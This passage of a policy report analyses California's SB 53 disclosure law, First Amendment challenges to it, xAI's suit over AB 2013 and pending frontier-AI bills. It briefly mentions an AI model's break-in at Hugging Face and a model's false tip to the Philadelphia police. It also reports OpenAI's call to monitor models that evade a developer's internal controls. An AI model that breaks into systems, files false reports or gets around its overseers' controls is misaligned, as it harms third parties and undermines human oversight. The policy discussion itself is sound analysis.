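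Ziosi and colleagues, in their study for the Carnegie Endowment, see a different purpose for publication. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that helps legislators choose better rules later, so a disclosure could be useful even if it had no effect on the company that made it. Ziosi and colleagues still argue that California should go beyond SB 53, with stronger independent evaluation and a response to AI systems that might fully automate AI research. Some of the study's contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the subject. One writer now works for Anthropic, another for the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

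Disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led to proposals for new rules. On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

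This would fill part of the gap that the break-in exposed. It would not cover some unwanted actions by a model outside the company, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no confidential information. Unless legislators also required disclosure, a developer could detect a break-in promptly through monitoring and still leave the public to learn about it from the victim.

### The constitutional objection

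Some companies argue that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Applied to SB 53, the argument would have four premises:

1. SB 53 makes developers publish statements that they might prefer not to make.
2. Those statements include contested opinions about catastrophe, so they are more than simple facts about a product.
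3. A law that compels such opinions must pass strict scrutiny, which means that the government must have a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law.
4. SB 53 is not narrowly tailored, because developers could send the same information to the state in confidence.

The first premise is plainly true, and most of the dispute would be about the second. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about commercial services under a much more lenient test. A model's release date and languages clearly qualify, and a statement that a company ran a certain test and got a certain score probably does too.

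Developers would have a better argument against the safety framework requirement, because it makes a company describe how it approaches dangers that it may not believe in. They could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court that covers California found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that this compelled companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

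California could respond that whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a question about a product, not politics. SB 53 also lets a developer set its own thresholds and write that it considers the risk negligible. California seems to have the better argument about the test results, but its argument about the framework is less clear-cut.

The third premise depends on the second. If a court treats the required statements as ordinary commercial disclosure, California has to meet only the more lenient test. If strict scrutiny applies, preventing mass deaths is about as compelling a reason as a government can have, so the case would depend on whether confidential reports would serve that purpose equally well. The two complaints against OpenAI are useful evidence for California because a nonprofit identified both problems from public documents, which only state officials could have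 done if the reports had been confidential.

Even a successful challenge might not end all of SB 53. The law's provisions are severable, so a court can strike down one and leave the rest. The requirement to report incidents confidentially could survive a ruling against the requirement to publish frameworks.

xAI has brought a related case against AB 2013, California's law on training data. It sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that its data sets are valuable precisely because they are not public. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its supposed secrets only in general terms. That was a preliminary ruling, so it didn't settle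 whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

A win for xAI on trade secrets would threaten SB 53 less than a win on free speech would. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, so it is harder to argue that the law destroys them. A broad ruling that states can't make AI companies describe their products would threaten both laws.

The federal government may also bring cases of this kind. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to identify laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. CSIS notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

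### Bills that would add checks

Several pending bills would give officials more power to check what companies publish or act on it. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in Congress, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. Trahan has since revised it. The revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill had not become law by December 4.

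The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, so companies should still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois. The larger change would come after publication, when a federal regulator could test a model itself and stop its release if an outside reader spotted a dangerous result in the system card. California's attorney general, by contrast, can only sue the company for breaking SB 53 or an older law. However, the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to decide case by case which models are too dangerous to release.

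State legislators have proposed other ways to strengthen published promises. A Michigan bill would require outside audits, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. New York's Senate Bill 10456 would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which would address the objection that a company can comply by promising almost nothing. A state that adopted only one of these measures would leave companies an easy way around it, because they could promise little and pass the audit, or publish an adequate framework and not follow it.
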